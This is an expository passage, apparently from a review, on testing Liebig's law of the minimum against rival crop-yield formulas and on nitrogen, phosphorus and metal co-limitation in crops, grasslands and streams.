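The rival formulas usually fit the data about equally well, so closeness of fit is a poor guide for choosing between them. They also aren't special cases of each other, so the ordinary statistical tests can't be used to compare them. Economists have mostly relied on a method that goes back to the statistician David Cox. They assume one formula is true, calculate how well the rival should fit in that case, and reject the first formula if the rival's actual fit is too far from that. They then repeat the test with the formulas swapped, and may end up rejecting both or neither.

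Ackello-Ogutu and colleagues applied a test of this kind to maize grown with varying amounts of phosphorus and potassium. Chambers and Lichtenberg (1994) report in *A Nonparametric Approach to the von Liebig-Paris Technology* that the results tended to reject the quadratic and square-root polynomials but not the minimum rule with straight-line responses.

Grimm and colleagues then took five of Hexem and Heady's trials, one per crop, and tested the minimum rule against the polynomial Hexem and Heady had chosen for that crop. The layout of the plots suited the polynomials, which gave them an advantage. The table shows the most profitable nitrogen rate under each formula, in pounds per acre, the share of the variation in yield that each formula explains, and the result of the test. The test did not reject the minimum rule for any crop.

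| Crop | Nitrogen, polynomial | Nitrogen, minimum rule | Fit, polynomial | Fit, minimum rule | Polynomial rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 254 | 140 | 94% | 95% | Yes |
| Maize silage | 182 | 120 | 76% | 71% | No |
| Wheat | 143 | 140 | 76% | 76% | Yes |
| Cotton | 118 | 105 | 93% | 96% | Yes |
| Sugar beet | 275 | 197 | 62% | 62% | No |

The statistical results are a poor guide to how much the choice of formula matters to farmers. For wheat, the test clearly rejected the quadratic, yet the two formulas recommend almost the same amount of nitrogen. For sugar beet, the recommendations differ by 78 pounds, but the test couldn't separate the formulas. The estimate of 197 pounds for the start of the sugar beet plateau has a standard error of 48, so the data hardly rule out the 275 pounds recommended by the polynomial.

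The silage result depends on the version of the test used. An older version rejected the minimum rule for silage but did not reject the polynomial. Grimm and colleagues preferred a corrected version because the older one rejects true formulas too often in small samples. That choice is reasonable, but the minimum rule at best ties with the polynomial on silage.

Outperforming a polynomial is a small achievement, since few agronomists think a parabola describes how plants grow. Baule's product rule is a more serious rival to the minimum rule because it also levels off. *A comparison of alternative crop response models* (Frank, Beattie and Embleton, 1990) compared the product rule with the quadratic and the straight-line minimum rule on a well-known set of maize trials with nitrogen and phosphorus. The tests favoured the product rule. Frank and colleagues also argued that a farmer who applies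 fertiliser according to the product rule loses relatively little if the rule turns out to be wrong.

Two years later, Paris re-examined the same maize data and reached the opposite conclusion. He added his curved version of the minimum rule, which Frank and colleagues had not included. Chambers and Lichtenberg report that his tests rejected the two polynomials and the straight-line minimum rule at the 1% level and the product rule at the 5% level, but did not reject the curved minimum rule. *The Return of von Liebig's “Law of the Minimum”* (1992) also favours a minimum rule over the product rule, for maize with nitrogen and phosphorus and for cotton with nitrogen and water.

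The two studies of the maize data disagree less than they seem to. Both rejected the quadratic, and both rejected straight lines that stop at a sharp corner. Frank and colleagues treated the failure of the straight lines as a failure of the minimum rule, but the fault may have been in the lines. The studies still disagree about whether nitrogen can partly make up for phosphorus, and the evidence there against the product rule is thin, since it consists of a rejection at the 5% level on one set of trials. Llewelyn and Featherstone later used a computer model of maize to generate yields, and found support for both the product rule and the curved minimum rule.

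Researchers agree more widely that yields level off. Cerrato and Blackmer compared five curves for nitrogen on maize and found that a parabola joined to a plateau worked best. Chambers and Lichtenberg found plateaus throughout a three-year Maryland trial of maize grown after different winter cover crops. Their method, which is less convincing than it looks, was to draw a boundary around the observed yields and test whether it levelled off with weather and cover crop held fixed. Such a boundary can't rise above the observed yields, so it would probably show a plateau even if the true curve were still climbing. The trial also varied only nitrogen, so it can't show whether one nutrient replaces another.

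### Testing the minimum rule without a rival

All these tests depend on which curves the economist chooses. In *A strong test of the von Liebig hypothesis* (1998; journal version 2000), Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs avoided choosing a curve by testing the one prediction that every version of the minimum rule shares. Where nitrogen limits the crop, plots that differ only in water must have the same yield apart from random error, and so must plots that differ only in nitrogen where water limits the crop.

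On a chart of the 13 combinations, with water on the horizontal axis and nitrogen on the vertical, a rising line divides the plots short of nitrogen from those short of water. The line's position isn't known in advance, so Berck and colleagues listed every way it could divide the 13 points. This gave 82 distinct patterns of which yields should be equal and which should be higher. They then measured how much worse each pattern fitted the data than a model that gave each combination its own average yield.

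They did this for 12 of Hexem and Heady's maize and wheat experiments. At least one of the 82 patterns fitted within random error in four experiments, but none did in the other eight. The procedure favoured the minimum rule, since one fitting pattern out of 82 was enough and the cutoff was lenient. One of the eight failed narrowly, with a score of 21.5 against a cutoff of 21.03, but the others scored between 28 and 86.

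A second check tested whether yields rose along the stretches that should be level under the minimum rule, as they would if the less scarce input still helped a little. In all 12 experiments, at least one pattern passed this check. This is only weak support for the minimum rule, because rises in one place can cancel falls in another. But it means the eight failures aren't clear evidence for the product rule or any other replacement.

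The minimum rule did well in 1987 and badly here, with data from the same book, but the two studies applied different tests. Grimm and colleagues tested whether the rule did better than a polynomial, while Berck and colleagues tested whether it was accurate to within the error of the experiment. A formula can outperform a polynomial without being that accurate. Curvature cannot explain the failures either, because the 82 patterns allow for any rising curve. Berck and colleagues concluded only that the rule does not consistently explain yields "at the level of aggregation" of these experimental plots, so it might still hold for each plant.

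### How an uneven field smooths the curve

A hypothetical field of three equal patches, where every plant obeys the minimum rule, illustrates Berck and Helfand's averaging argument. The patches have enough soil water for 4, 6 and 8 t/ha of grain. The farmer spreads nitrogen evenly, and every 20 kg/ha supports 1 t/ha of grain. Each patch yields the smaller of what its water and its nitrogen allow. The last column shows a field with the same average water spread evenly, so that every patch has enough for 6 t/ha.

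| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Dry patch | Middle patch | Wet patch | Field average (t/ha) | Even field (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 120 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 160 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 200 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.0 | 6 |

Each patch's yield curve has a sharp corner, but the field's average curve bends gradually. The second 40 kg of nitrogen adds 2 t/ha to the average yield, the third adds 1.3, the fourth 0.7 and the fifth nothing. With hundreds of patches instead of three, the average curve becomes smooth.

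Berck and Helfand give the general result. If the field yield is Y and the evenly spread input is x, then

dY/dx = a × (share of the field where x is limiting)

where a is the extra yield that one more unit of x gives where it is limiting. In the example, nitrogen limits all three patches up to 80 kg, two of them up to 120, one up to 160 and none after that. As x increases, the share can only shrink, so the curve always flattens and never suddenly steepens.

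The shape of the curve depends on how the other input varies across the field. If soil water takes every value between a low and a high limit equally often, the field curve is a straight line, then part of a parabola, then a plateau, much like the curve that Cerrato and Blackmer found best for maize. If soil water follows an exponential distribution, with many dry spots and a few very wet ones, the field curve is exactly Mitscherlich's. The curve he took to be a law of plant growth could therefore come from plants that strictly follow the minimum rule.

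Uneven ground also lowers the yield. At 120 kg of nitrogen, the uneven field gives 5.3 t/ha and the even one gives 6. The dry patch loses grain for lack of water, while the extra water in the wet patch goes unused for lack of nitrogen. Berck and Helfand (1990) prove in *Mathematical Appendices for: Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions* that, in general, spreading an input more unevenly with the same average never raises the total yield.

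At 120 kg of nitrogen, extra nitrogen raises yield only in the wet patch of the uneven field, and extra water raises it only in the dry patch. The field as a whole therefore responds to each input alone, like the two sandwich kitchens with different shortages.

Real fields are uneven enough for this to matter. Berck and Helfand cite measurements by Nielsen, Biggar and Erh, who found that water moved through the soil at widely varying rates even on land that seemed uniform. Sprinklers also water unevenly. Richard Perrin's work on fertiliser advice is consistent with this. The plateau formula gave slightly more profitable advice than the quadratic when he knew the soil of each site, but the quadratic gave much more profitable advice when he knew only average soil conditions. A farmer who spreads one rate over a whole mixed field may therefore do better with the quadratic, even if no single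 plant responds the way it predicts.

The argument could be hard to disprove, because some pattern of soil variation can account for almost any gently flattening curve. To use the argument as evidence for the minimum rule, a researcher would have to measure the variation separately and show that it produces the observed yield curve. Without such measurements, Berck and Helfand have shown only that smooth field curves are compatible with the rule. This still weakens the case for the product rule from plot trials, including the case made by Frank and colleagues, because the plots may have been uneven too.

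### Plateaus that move from year to year

The yield plateau varies between years with the weather, just as it varies between patches with the soil. It may be 8 t/ha in a wet season and 4 t/ha in a dry one, so a single fixed plateau fits neither. Economists call a plateau that varies at random a stochastic plateau. In *A Cox parametric bootstrap test of the von Liebig hypotheses*, Kaitibie, Nganje and colleagues (2007) compared a straight line leading to a stochastic plateau with a switching regression, which is another version of the minimum rule. The stochastic plateau fitted better. Their data were weight gains of livestock on different allowances of forage, so the finding may not carry over to crops.

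A plateau that varies from year to year changes how much fertiliser farmers should apply. When yield rises in a straight line to a fixed plateau, fertiliser pays either all the way to the plateau or not at all, so modest price changes don't affect the best rate. But if wet and dry years are equally common and every 20 kg of nitrogen again supports one tonne of grain, going from 80 to 160 kg/ha adds 4 t/ha in wet years and nothing in dry ones, an average of 2 t/ha. If 2 tonnes of grain are worth more than 80 kg of nitrogen, the farmer should fertilise for the wet year, even though the extra nitrogen is wasted in dry years. A farmer who aimed for the average plateau of 6 t/ha would apply only 120 kg/ha, which is too little.

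### Wheat short of both water and nitrogen

In dry regions, wheat often runs short of water and nitrogen in the same season. The Australian agronomist Victor Sadras proposed measuring how evenly the two shortages are balanced. In *A quantitative top-down view of interactions between stresses*, Sadras (2005) started from Bloom, Chapin and Mooney's hypothesis that a plant grows best when all resources limit it equally. He restated it as a testable claim about crops, that for a given total amount of stress, growth increases with the degree of co-limitation.

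The simplest measure comes from Cossani, Slafer and Savin (2010), in *Co-limitation of nitrogen and water, and yield and resource-use efficiencies*. They divided the nitrogen that a crop took up by the amount it would need for its maximum attainable yield, did the same for water, and computed

C = 1 − |nitrogen ratio − water ratio|

A crop with 90% of the nitrogen it needs and 50% of the water has a C of 0.6. C is 1 for a crop with 70% of each, but also for a crop with 10% of each, so it means little without a measure of total stress.

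Cossani and colleagues grew bread wheat, durum wheat and barley in four experiments over three seasons, under different nitrogen rates and water regimes. Yields were 3.8 to 8.1 t/ha below the attainable maximum. The gap widened with stress. It narrowed as water and nitrogen limited growth more equally, mainly because the crops then produced more grain per millimetre of water.

In an earlier Australian study, *Crop rotation effect on wheat grain yield*, Sadras, Baldock and colleagues (2004) grew wheat after four different preceding crops over three seasons. At sowing, the soil held between 47 and 253 kg/ha of inorganic nitrogen and between 33 and 107 mm of water that plants could use. They used a crop simulation model to estimate daily water and nitrogen stress, then combined the estimates into seasonal indices. Yields ranged from 2.5 to 4.8 t/ha and were unrelated to water stress alone or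 nitrogen stress alone. Total stress explained 43% of the variation in yield. Dividing the degree of co-limitation, which measures how balanced the two stresses were, by total stress gave an index that explained 65%.

Liebig's minimum rule predicts the same thing, so this is not evidence against it, even though the word "co-limitation" suggests a rival theory. Under the minimum rule, the crop with 90% of its nitrogen and 50% of its water reaches 50% of its potential, while the crop with 70% of each reaches 70%. Under the product rule, the figures are 45% and 49%. Balance helps under both rules, but far more under Liebig's. Sadras also defines co-limitation broadly, requiring only that the response to two inputs together exceed the response to either alone. This definition includes serial limitation, which a single plant that follows the minimum rule can show.

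A factorial wheat trial in *Management and Characterization of Abiotic Stress via PhénoField®* (2019) gives a more direct answer. Wheat short of both water and nitrogen yielded 8.3 t/ha. It yielded 8.0 t/ha with nitrogen alone, which is no real difference, 9.7 with water alone, and 11.4 with both. Nitrogen raised the yield only when the crop had enough water, by 1.7 t/ha, which is serial limitation with water first. The product rule predicts about 9.3 t/ha (8.0 × 9.7 / 8.3) for the plots with both, about 2 t/ha too low. This was one trial in one season, but it is as clear a case for the minimum rule as any in this literature.

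Water and nitrogen don't reach the plant independently. In *Water deficit affects the nitrogen nutrition index of winter wheat*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied wheat under controlled water supply, starting from the observation that drought reduces the nitrogen a crop takes up and uses. This is a problem for any index based on uptake. A well-fertilised crop in dry soil might get half the water it needs and, because of the drought, take up only 55% of the nitrogen it needs. Its C would be 0.95, which would suggest almost perfect co-limitation, although more fertiliser would not help.

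Indices based on simulation avoid that problem but depend on the simulation being right. In the 2026 conference abstract *Modelling response of wheat genotypes to combined nitrogen × water stress*, Ur-Rahman, Muzamil and colleagues judged that most crop growth models are not yet fit to estimate yield accurately when shortages occur at critical stages such as booting, when the ear swells inside the leaf sheath. Timing matters because a crop can be short of nitrogen one month and water the next. A seasonal total would then show two shortages, even if only one was limiting growth on any given day.

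### What one variety in one season leaves out

Single-crop trials isolate the response of one kind of plant well. The researcher sets the inputs, plants one variety and controls the weeds, so a difference in yield between two plots comes from the inputs, the soil or chance. Because every plot grows the same variety, the plants' requirements hardly change during the experiment. Under the law of the minimum, the nutrient in shortest supply relative to the plants' needs limits growth, and a trial of one variety can vary only the supply.

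The need also changes over decades. *Higher balance between N and water drives genetic yield gain* reports a comparison of Australian wheat varieties released between 1958 and 2015, grown side by side in nine environments. Yield rose by about 20 kg/ha for each year of release, or roughly a tonne per hectare in fifty years. According to GroundCover's *Researchers look at drought nitrogen link*, newer varieties take up more nitrogen for each millimetre of water they use, and selection for yield has increased co-limitation. Breeders chose the highest-yielding plants, which turned out to use the two inputs more evenly, although breeders were not aiming for that balance. A trial with a single variety would have missed this change.

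A fertiliser trial on a single crop cannot show competition between species. If phosphorus is scarce on a wheat plot, the wheat grows badly, because the researcher has removed any plants that might take its place. In a meadow or a lake, species that need less phosphorus can spread at the expense of the others, so total growth may respond to added nutrients quite differently from the growth of any one species.

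## Factorial nutrient additions in plant and algal communities

Many species in a meadow or lake compete for the same nutrients, and one can be short of phosphorus while its neighbour is short of nitrogen. To test what limits the whole community, ecologists run factorial experiments, usually adding nitrogen, phosphorus, both or neither. On land they fertilise plots of grass, forest or tundra, and in water they add dissolved nutrients to samples of algae or to the surfaces where algae grow. Days or years later, they measure the biomass of everything that photosynthesises, often using chlorophyll instead of weight for algae.

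### How to score an experiment

Biomass in a forest plot and biomass in a flask of algae have no common unit, so ecologists compare each treatment with its own untreated control. The usual measure is the log response ratio. For nitrogen it is

ln(N / C)

where N is the biomass with added nitrogen, C is the biomass of the control, and ln is the natural logarithm. A value of 0 means that nitrogen had no effect. A value of 0.5 means that it raised biomass to about 1.6 times the control, and 1.0 means 2.7 times. The ratios for phosphorus (P) and for both together (NP) work the same way.

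An interaction index then shows whether the two nutrients do more together than separately:

((NP + C) − (N + P)) / C

This index is the biomass gain from adding both nutrients, minus the two separate gains, as a fraction of the control. A positive value is a synergistic response. The index has to use untransformed biomass, because logarithms can hide synergy. If each nutrient alone doubles the biomass and both together quadruple it, the joint gain is 300%, the separate gains total 200%, and the index is 1. But the log ratios are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39, which makes the two effects look additive.

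### Average responses on land and in water

For decades, most ecologists thought that phosphorus limited growth in lakes and that nitrogen limited it on land and in the sea. Elser, Bracken and colleagues (2007), in *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers*, tested this against 1,069 experiments, about 60% of them in fresh water. They accepted only studies that had manipulated both nutrients, because a researcher who expects phosphorus to matter may test only phosphorus.

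The results supported the old view only for the sea, where nitrogen had the stronger effect, but most of the marine data came from shallow coastal waters, where phosphorus-rich pollution may have exaggerated the nitrogen shortage. On land and in fresh water, nitrogen alone and phosphorus alone raised biomass by about the same amount on average. Forests (mostly tropical) and algae on lake beds responded more to phosphorus. Tundra responded more to nitrogen, though only seven experiments covered it. Floating algae in lakes and attached algae in streams responded about equally to each nutrient.

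In all three environments, adding both nutrients produced a much larger response than adding either alone, and the response to both was largest in fresh water. Elser and colleagues thought this was most likely because adding one nutrient soon makes the other limiting, which would mean that the natural supplies of the two are nearly balanced. This is Liebig's idea of the next minimum, so the synergy is not evidence against the law of the minimum.

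Averages also can't show what limits growth in any particular place. Suppose adding nitrogen doubles the algae in one pond and adding phosphorus does nothing, while in a second pond the effects are reversed. The average shows a response to both nutrients, although each pond responds to only one.

### The count of 641 experiments

Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, avoided this problem by scoring each experiment separately. They used the 641 experiments in the same database that had all four treatments. They counted a treatment as having an effect only if it changed biomass by more than a fixed threshold, 38.5% in their main analysis, and used the same cutoff (0.385) for the interaction index.

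| Result | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% |
| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% |
| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% |
| Some negative response | 95 | 15% |
| No response | 131 | 20% |

Harpole and colleagues count only simultaneous and independent co-limitation as strict co-limitation. These two categories made up 28% of the experiments, compared with 37% for serial and single limitation, which both fit the law of the minimum. The shares were similar on land, in fresh water and in the sea.

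They also found a synergistic response in 54% of the experiments. This figure is more striking, but it is less informative about the law because serial limitation is also synergistic. The simultaneous and serial groups, together with 36 of the 65 independent cases, account for 291 experiments, or 45% of the total. The other synergistic responses presumably come from the negative group, which includes 59 experiments where one nutrient alone reduced biomass and adding both reversed the loss.

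Those losses are a problem for the minimum rule, under which extra fertiliser may have no effect but should never do harm. Harpole and colleagues doubt that the fertiliser was toxic, because a toxic dose should still do harm when the other nutrient is added. They suggest that plants take up too much of the added nutrient and become more unbalanced internally. Some of the losses are probably sampling error, since they became more common when the threshold was lower.

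### How the threshold changes the result

Harpole and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 38.5% because many of the original papers did not report how much the replicates of a treatment varied, so they could not run an ordinary significance test on every experiment. They sorted the 124 experiments they could test by significance at the 5% level, then looked for the threshold that best reproduced that sorting. They acknowledge that any such threshold is arbitrary.

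The choice of threshold strongly affects the separate categories. Raising it produces far fewer cases of independent co-limitation, more simultaneous co-limitation and more experiments with no response. The strict total varies less, partly because its two components move in opposite directions. It falls from about 40% of experiments at a threshold of 5% to about 25% at thresholds above 200%.

The example field from the earlier sections shows how this can mislead. Under the minimum rule it yields 5.0 t/ha with nothing added, 5.0 with nitrogen, 6.0 with phosphorus and 9.0 with both. Nitrogen therefore raises the yield by 0%, phosphorus by 20% and both by 80%. Because 20% is below the threshold, it counts as no response, and the field is classified as simultaneously co-limited. But the field is serially limited, with phosphorus first, and any threshold below 20% would have classified it correctly.

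The next table scores the same field under all three formulas.

| Formula | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Both | Interaction index | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.60 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
| Adding reciprocals | 26% | 50% | 118% | 0.42 | Serial limitation |
| Product rule | 50% | 80% | 170% | 0.40 | Independent co-limitation |

The scores for the first two formulas are nearly reversed. The field that obeys Liebig's law exactly is scored as co-limited. The field in which reciprocals add is scored as serially limited, the category Harpole and colleagues describe as closest to Liebig's law, even though relieving either shortage there always helps.

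Other fields have this problem too. Under the minimum rule, if the next-scarcest nutrient would support less than 38.5% more growth than the scarcest one, adding the scarcest nutrient alone will never raise growth enough to count as a response. If adding both nutrients does raise it enough, the experiment will be scored as simultaneous co-limitation.

Harpole and colleagues concede that simultaneous co-limitation could be a special case of Liebig's law, in which two equally scarce nutrients act as one. They object that this is not what people usually mean by the law, and they conclude that their data reject the law in at least one study in four. That conclusion is too strong. The law allows two nutrients to be equally scarce, and with this threshold they only have to be roughly so. Without the simultaneous cases, the evidence against the law is the 65 independent cases, or about one study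 in ten.

One of their results counts against near-ties as the whole explanation. If near-ties were common, co-limitation should appear more often where the environment supplies nitrogen and phosphorus in balanced proportions. In the 115 experiments with the necessary measurements, the ratio of total nitrogen to total phosphorus did not predict the type of limitation. This is a weak test, though, because the totals include forms of both nutrients that plants can't use.

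### Why another index found mostly antagonism

*The Frequency and Magnitude of Non-Additive Responses to Multiple Nutrient Enrichment* (Allgeier, Rosemond and Layman, 2011) appears to reach the opposite conclusion from the same database. Across 653 experiments, it classed 37% of responses as synergistic and 63% as antagonistic, meaning that the two nutrients together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In 23% of the experiments, adding both nutrients produced less biomass than adding one of them alone.

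Their index is

ln(NP / (N + P))

and it doesn't include the control. In most cases N, P and NP are the total biomass in each treatment, not the gain over the control, so N + P counts the original biomass twice. If fertiliser has no effect at all, the three values are equal and the index is ln(1/2), or −0.69, which is strongly "antagonistic". The example field under the minimum rule scores ln(9/11), or −0.20, so it also counts as antagonistic, even though both nutrients together add 4 t/ha and the separate gains add up to only 1.

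The two studies therefore conflict much less than their conclusions do. For total biomass, Allgeier and colleagues' index is zero when Harpole and colleagues' index is 1, so Allgeier and colleagues require a much larger interaction to class an experiment as synergistic. Unless one of the nutrients reduces growth, adding both has to at least double the biomass. This requirement probably explains much of the difference between habitats that Allgeier and colleagues report. On land, where responses to fertiliser tend to be smaller, they classed only 18% of the experiments as synergistic. Of the 50 most synergistic experiments, 48 involved floating algae, which can multiply many times over in a few days.

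Harpole and colleagues criticised the index on other grounds. They correctly pointed out that a test for synergy alone can't separate simultaneous from serial limitation, and that it misses independent co-limitation when the separate effects add. They also objected to the logarithm, but it doesn't affect whether a response counts as synergistic, because Allgeier and colleagues add the two biomasses before taking it.

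Allgeier and colleagues also found a second cluster of experiments with very strong synergy, and 62 of the 82 experiments in it came from a single study of upland lakes by Maberly and colleagues. In those lakes, adding both nutrients typically produced about seven times as much algae as the two single treatments combined. The 641 experiments probably include most of these 62, since they come from the same database. If so, this one study could account for as many as half of the 114 cases of simultaneous co-limitation. The database treats each lake as a separate experiment, which is reasonable for describing lakes but makes the shares in both counts a poor guide to how common each pattern is in nature.

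### Grasslands on five continents

Researchers in the Nutrient Network run the same experiment at sites around the world, which avoids the differences in dose, plot size and method found in a survey of published experiments. Fay, Prober and colleagues (2015), in *Grassland productivity is limited by multiple nutrients*, report on 42 of the network's sites, which range from desert grassland to alpine meadow. At each site, researchers applied all eight combinations of three treatments (nitrogen, phosphorus, and potassium with micronutrients) to plots of 5 by 5 metres. They harvested samples of each year's growth for three to five years.

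On average, nitrogen raised growth by 18%, phosphorus by 9% and the two together by 40%. The joint gain is larger than both the 27% sum of the separate gains and the 29% that the product rule predicts. But these averages combine very different sites, so they have the same weakness as the averages for the two ponds.

At least one treatment raised growth at 31 of the 42 sites. The published abstract of *Grassland productivity is limited by multiple nutrients* (2015) counts 29 sites as co-limited by some pair of nutrients, while an earlier manuscript counted 24. Both figures use a looser definition than Harpole and colleagues' strict one. In the manuscript, nitrogen and phosphorus together raised growth significantly at 25 sites, and all 25 count as co-limited by the pair. The joint response was synergistic at 13 of these sites and smaller than the sum of the separate responses at the other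 12. A site that responds only to nitrogen could be among the 12, because its plots with both nutrients would also outgrow the controls.

Nitrogen alone had a significant effect at 10 sites and phosphorus alone at 8, so at most 8 sites (19%) could be independently co-limited by the two. Of the 25 sites that responded to the pair, at least 7 did not respond significantly to either nutrient alone. These sites could be simultaneously co-limited, or they could be serially limited with a response to the first nutrient that was too small to detect.

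Potassium and micronutrients had no effect on average, but they were involved in some form of limitation at 24 sites. An experiment that added only nitrogen and phosphorus would have missed this limitation.

### A Texas prairie and the Tibetan Plateau

One of the network's sites is a never-ploughed remnant of tallgrass prairie in Temple, Texas. Fay, Risch and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs*, analysed five years of results from its 24 plots. Nitrogen raised growth by 15%, phosphorus by 6% and both together by 33%. They call this synergistic co-limitation, though their statistical test only just supports an interaction (p = 0.05). All three increases fall below Harpole and colleagues' threshold of 38.5%, so the prairie would count with the 131 experiments that showed no response. A fixed threshold this high can therefore miss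 smaller effects that several years of grassland data can reveal.

Total growth in the prairie also does not show how differently the plant groups responded. Forbs (broad-leaved plants other than grasses) grew about 10% more with either nitrogen or phosphorus and 76% more with both. Grasses did not respond significantly to any nutrient, and their growth followed the amount of light reaching the lower canopy. Legumes declined with added nitrogen. Potassium and micronutrients had no significant effect on total growth, but with nitrogen they increased forb growth about as much as phosphorus did. The total hardly changed because the grasses lost roughly what the forbs gained.

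With all three additions, forbs made up 90% of the growth, and the annual *Ambrosia trifida* (giant ragweed) dominated the plots. The fertilised plots no longer had the same plant community as the controls, and much of the prairie's response was one fast-growing species replacing others.

Some studies of grasslands on the Tibetan Plateau have reported limitation by nitrogen, some by phosphorus and some by both. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Co-limitation of N and P is more prevalent in the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau*, combined results from 107 publications. Nitrogen increased growth above ground more than phosphorus did, and the two together increased it most. Phosphorus alone had no significant effect on growth below ground. The benefit of nitrogen rose with the dose up to about 25 grams per square metre per year (250 kg/ha) and then declined.

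The title claims more than this method can support. Dong and colleagues compared average effects and did not count how many sites showed each pattern. They also included studies that added only one of the nutrients, so the averages for nitrogen, phosphorus and both come partly from different sites. Serial limitation would also produce a larger average response to both nutrients together, as would a mixture of sites short of nitrogen and sites short of phosphorus.

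### Streams short of iron and zinc

Ecologists rarely test streams for a shortage of metals, because the water runs over rock and soil that contain them. In *Anaemic Streams*, Costello, Akinnifesi and colleagues (2026) did so in the eastern United States, from the Great Lakes to the Southeast. They fixed small cups to streambeds. Each cup slowly released nutrients through a porous glass disk, on which algae grew for three to four weeks. The 11 treatments included nitrogen, phosphorus, iron and zinc, separately and in several combinations.

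The main results are based on chlorophyll in 40 streams and use Harpole and colleagues' 38.5% threshold. Nitrogen was limiting or co-limiting in 30 streams, iron in 21, phosphorus in 20 and zinc in about a third. Nitrogen added alone raised biomass in 27 streams, iron in 17, phosphorus in 14 and zinc in 9. These numbers add up to 67, so many streams must have responded to more than one element added separately.

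This is independent co-limitation, the most common form of co-limitation in the survey. A single organism that follows the minimum rule can't show this pattern, so the stream results are stronger evidence against the rule, at least for whole communities, than the 641 older experiments. However, each treatment had at most five cups per stream, and sometimes as few as two survived. Testing 11 treatments also made it more likely that at least one would pass the threshold by chance.

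Metals might also produce independent responses by relieving a nitrogen shortage. Algae need iron for the enzymes that convert nitrate into a usable form, and some microbes need it to take nitrogen from the air. Where usable nitrogen is scarce, adding either nitrogen or iron could therefore help. The two would then partly replace each other, whereas the minimum rule applies only to essential resources, which can't replace each other. Costello and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they added metals with nitrogen or phosphorus, the joint response in co-limited streams was usually smaller than the sum of the separate responses. When they added nitrogen and phosphorus together, a joint response larger than the sum was the most common result, though it occurred in only 38% of co-limited streams.

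### What the biomass of a mixed community hides

If a meadow has two species, one short only of nitrogen and the other only of phosphorus, the meadow as a whole can show independent co-limitation even though every plant follows Liebig's law of the minimum.

The total therefore can't show whether two nutrients limit the same plant or different plants. Harpole and colleagues make this point themselves, and they criticize applying Liebig's law to communities, not to individual plants. They cite models in which competition produces co-limitation of the community even though each species follows Liebig's law.

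There is good evidence that species differ in this way. Harpole, Sullivan and colleagues (2016), in *Addition of multiple limiting resources reduces grassland diversity*, compared the species in fertilised and unfertilised plots at 45 Nutrient Network sites. Plots that received only nitrogen, only phosphorus or only the potassium mix came to differ from one another as much as from the controls. Each nutrient favoured different species. Adding more nutrients also reduced diversity, even at the 11 sites where total growth was not limited by several nutrients. Total growth can therefore stay flat while individual species gain or lose a lot.

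The result can also depend on which organisms the researcher measures. Taylor and colleagues added nitrogen and phosphorus to tanks that simulated a coastal lagoon and contained both eelgrass and floating algae. The algae bloomed and shaded the eelgrass, which grew poorly. The eelgrass response was the most antagonistic in Allgeier and colleagues' collection, while the algae in the same tanks responded synergistically.

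Chemical analysis of the plants offers a partial way around the problem. If only nitrogen limits growth, adding it should produce more plant tissue from the same supply of phosphorus, so the concentration of phosphorus in the tissue should fall. Bracken, Hillebrand and colleagues (2015), in *Signatures of nutrient limitation and co‐limitation*, looked for this dilution in 118 experiments and found it only in the sea. Across all the experiments, added phosphorus raised the concentration of nitrogen. They took this as a sign of co-limitation, but it could also occur because extra phosphorus encourages species that take nitrogen from the air. The analysis again covers whole communities.

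### Short experiments and long ones

In Elser and colleagues' database, experiments lasted about 7 days on average for floating algae, about 1,900 days (over five years) for grasslands and about 2,200 days for tundra. Researchers choose these periods to suit the organisms' lifespans, but the processes that occur in a week still differ from those that occur over five years.

In a short experiment, algae may use up the added nitrogen, run short of phosphorus, and then run short of nitrogen again. After a week, the researcher sees a response to both nutrients, although only one was limiting at any moment. In a long experiment, the mix of species changes, because the species that benefit most from a nutrient spread in the plots where it was added. Plots with extra nitrogen and plots with extra phosphorus may both eventually outgrow the controls, even if the original plants would have responded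 to only one of the nutrients.

The 641 experiments fit this account, because those that showed independent co-limitation tended to last longer. Long experiments may therefore exaggerate how common independent co-limitation is, and it is the one category that the minimum rule can't explain for a uniform community. But short experiments may miss real limitation, especially by slow-acting nutrients. At 37 Nutrient Network sites with complete records, the response to every treatment grew over the first three years, and the effects of phosphorus and potassium appeared later than the effect of nitrogen.

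The effects of added nutrients can also weaken over time. In Dong and colleagues' data from Tibet, the gain in aboveground growth shrank as experiments went on, which they attribute to a growing shortage of phosphorus in plots that received only nitrogen. Harpole and colleagues mention a hayed grassland where the effect of nitrogen disappeared over 17 years, possibly because potassium ran short. Management matters too. On the Texas prairie, nutrients had weak and inconsistent effects until 2012, when the researchers began clearing away dead vegetation each winter.

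### Nutrients that nobody added

An experiment that leaves out a scarce nutrient can fail to detect limitation by the nutrients it adds. Suppose potassium in the example field allows only 6 t/ha. Under the minimum rule, adding both nitrogen and phosphorus then raises the yield from 5 to 6 t/ha instead of 9. Because the gain is only 20%, the field is classified as having no response instead of simultaneous co-limitation, although its supplies of nitrogen and phosphorus haven't changed. Harpole and colleagues therefore consider their count of co-limited communities conservative.

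*Beyond N and P* (Bratt, Kazanski and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 68 experiments that included other nutrients and found that these often mattered as much as nitrogen and phosphorus. Only one of the marine studies tested nitrogen, phosphorus and another nutrient together. Costello and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 43% of fertilisation experiments found no limitation by nitrogen, phosphorus or the two combined, and they suspect that a lack of metals explains some of those results. Water can also limit growth. *Interactions among nutrients govern the global grassland biomass–precipitation relationship*, a study of 71 grasslands, found that adding nutrients strengthened the link between rainfall and growth, and that this change was related to whether a site was limited by nitrogen, phosphorus, both or neither.

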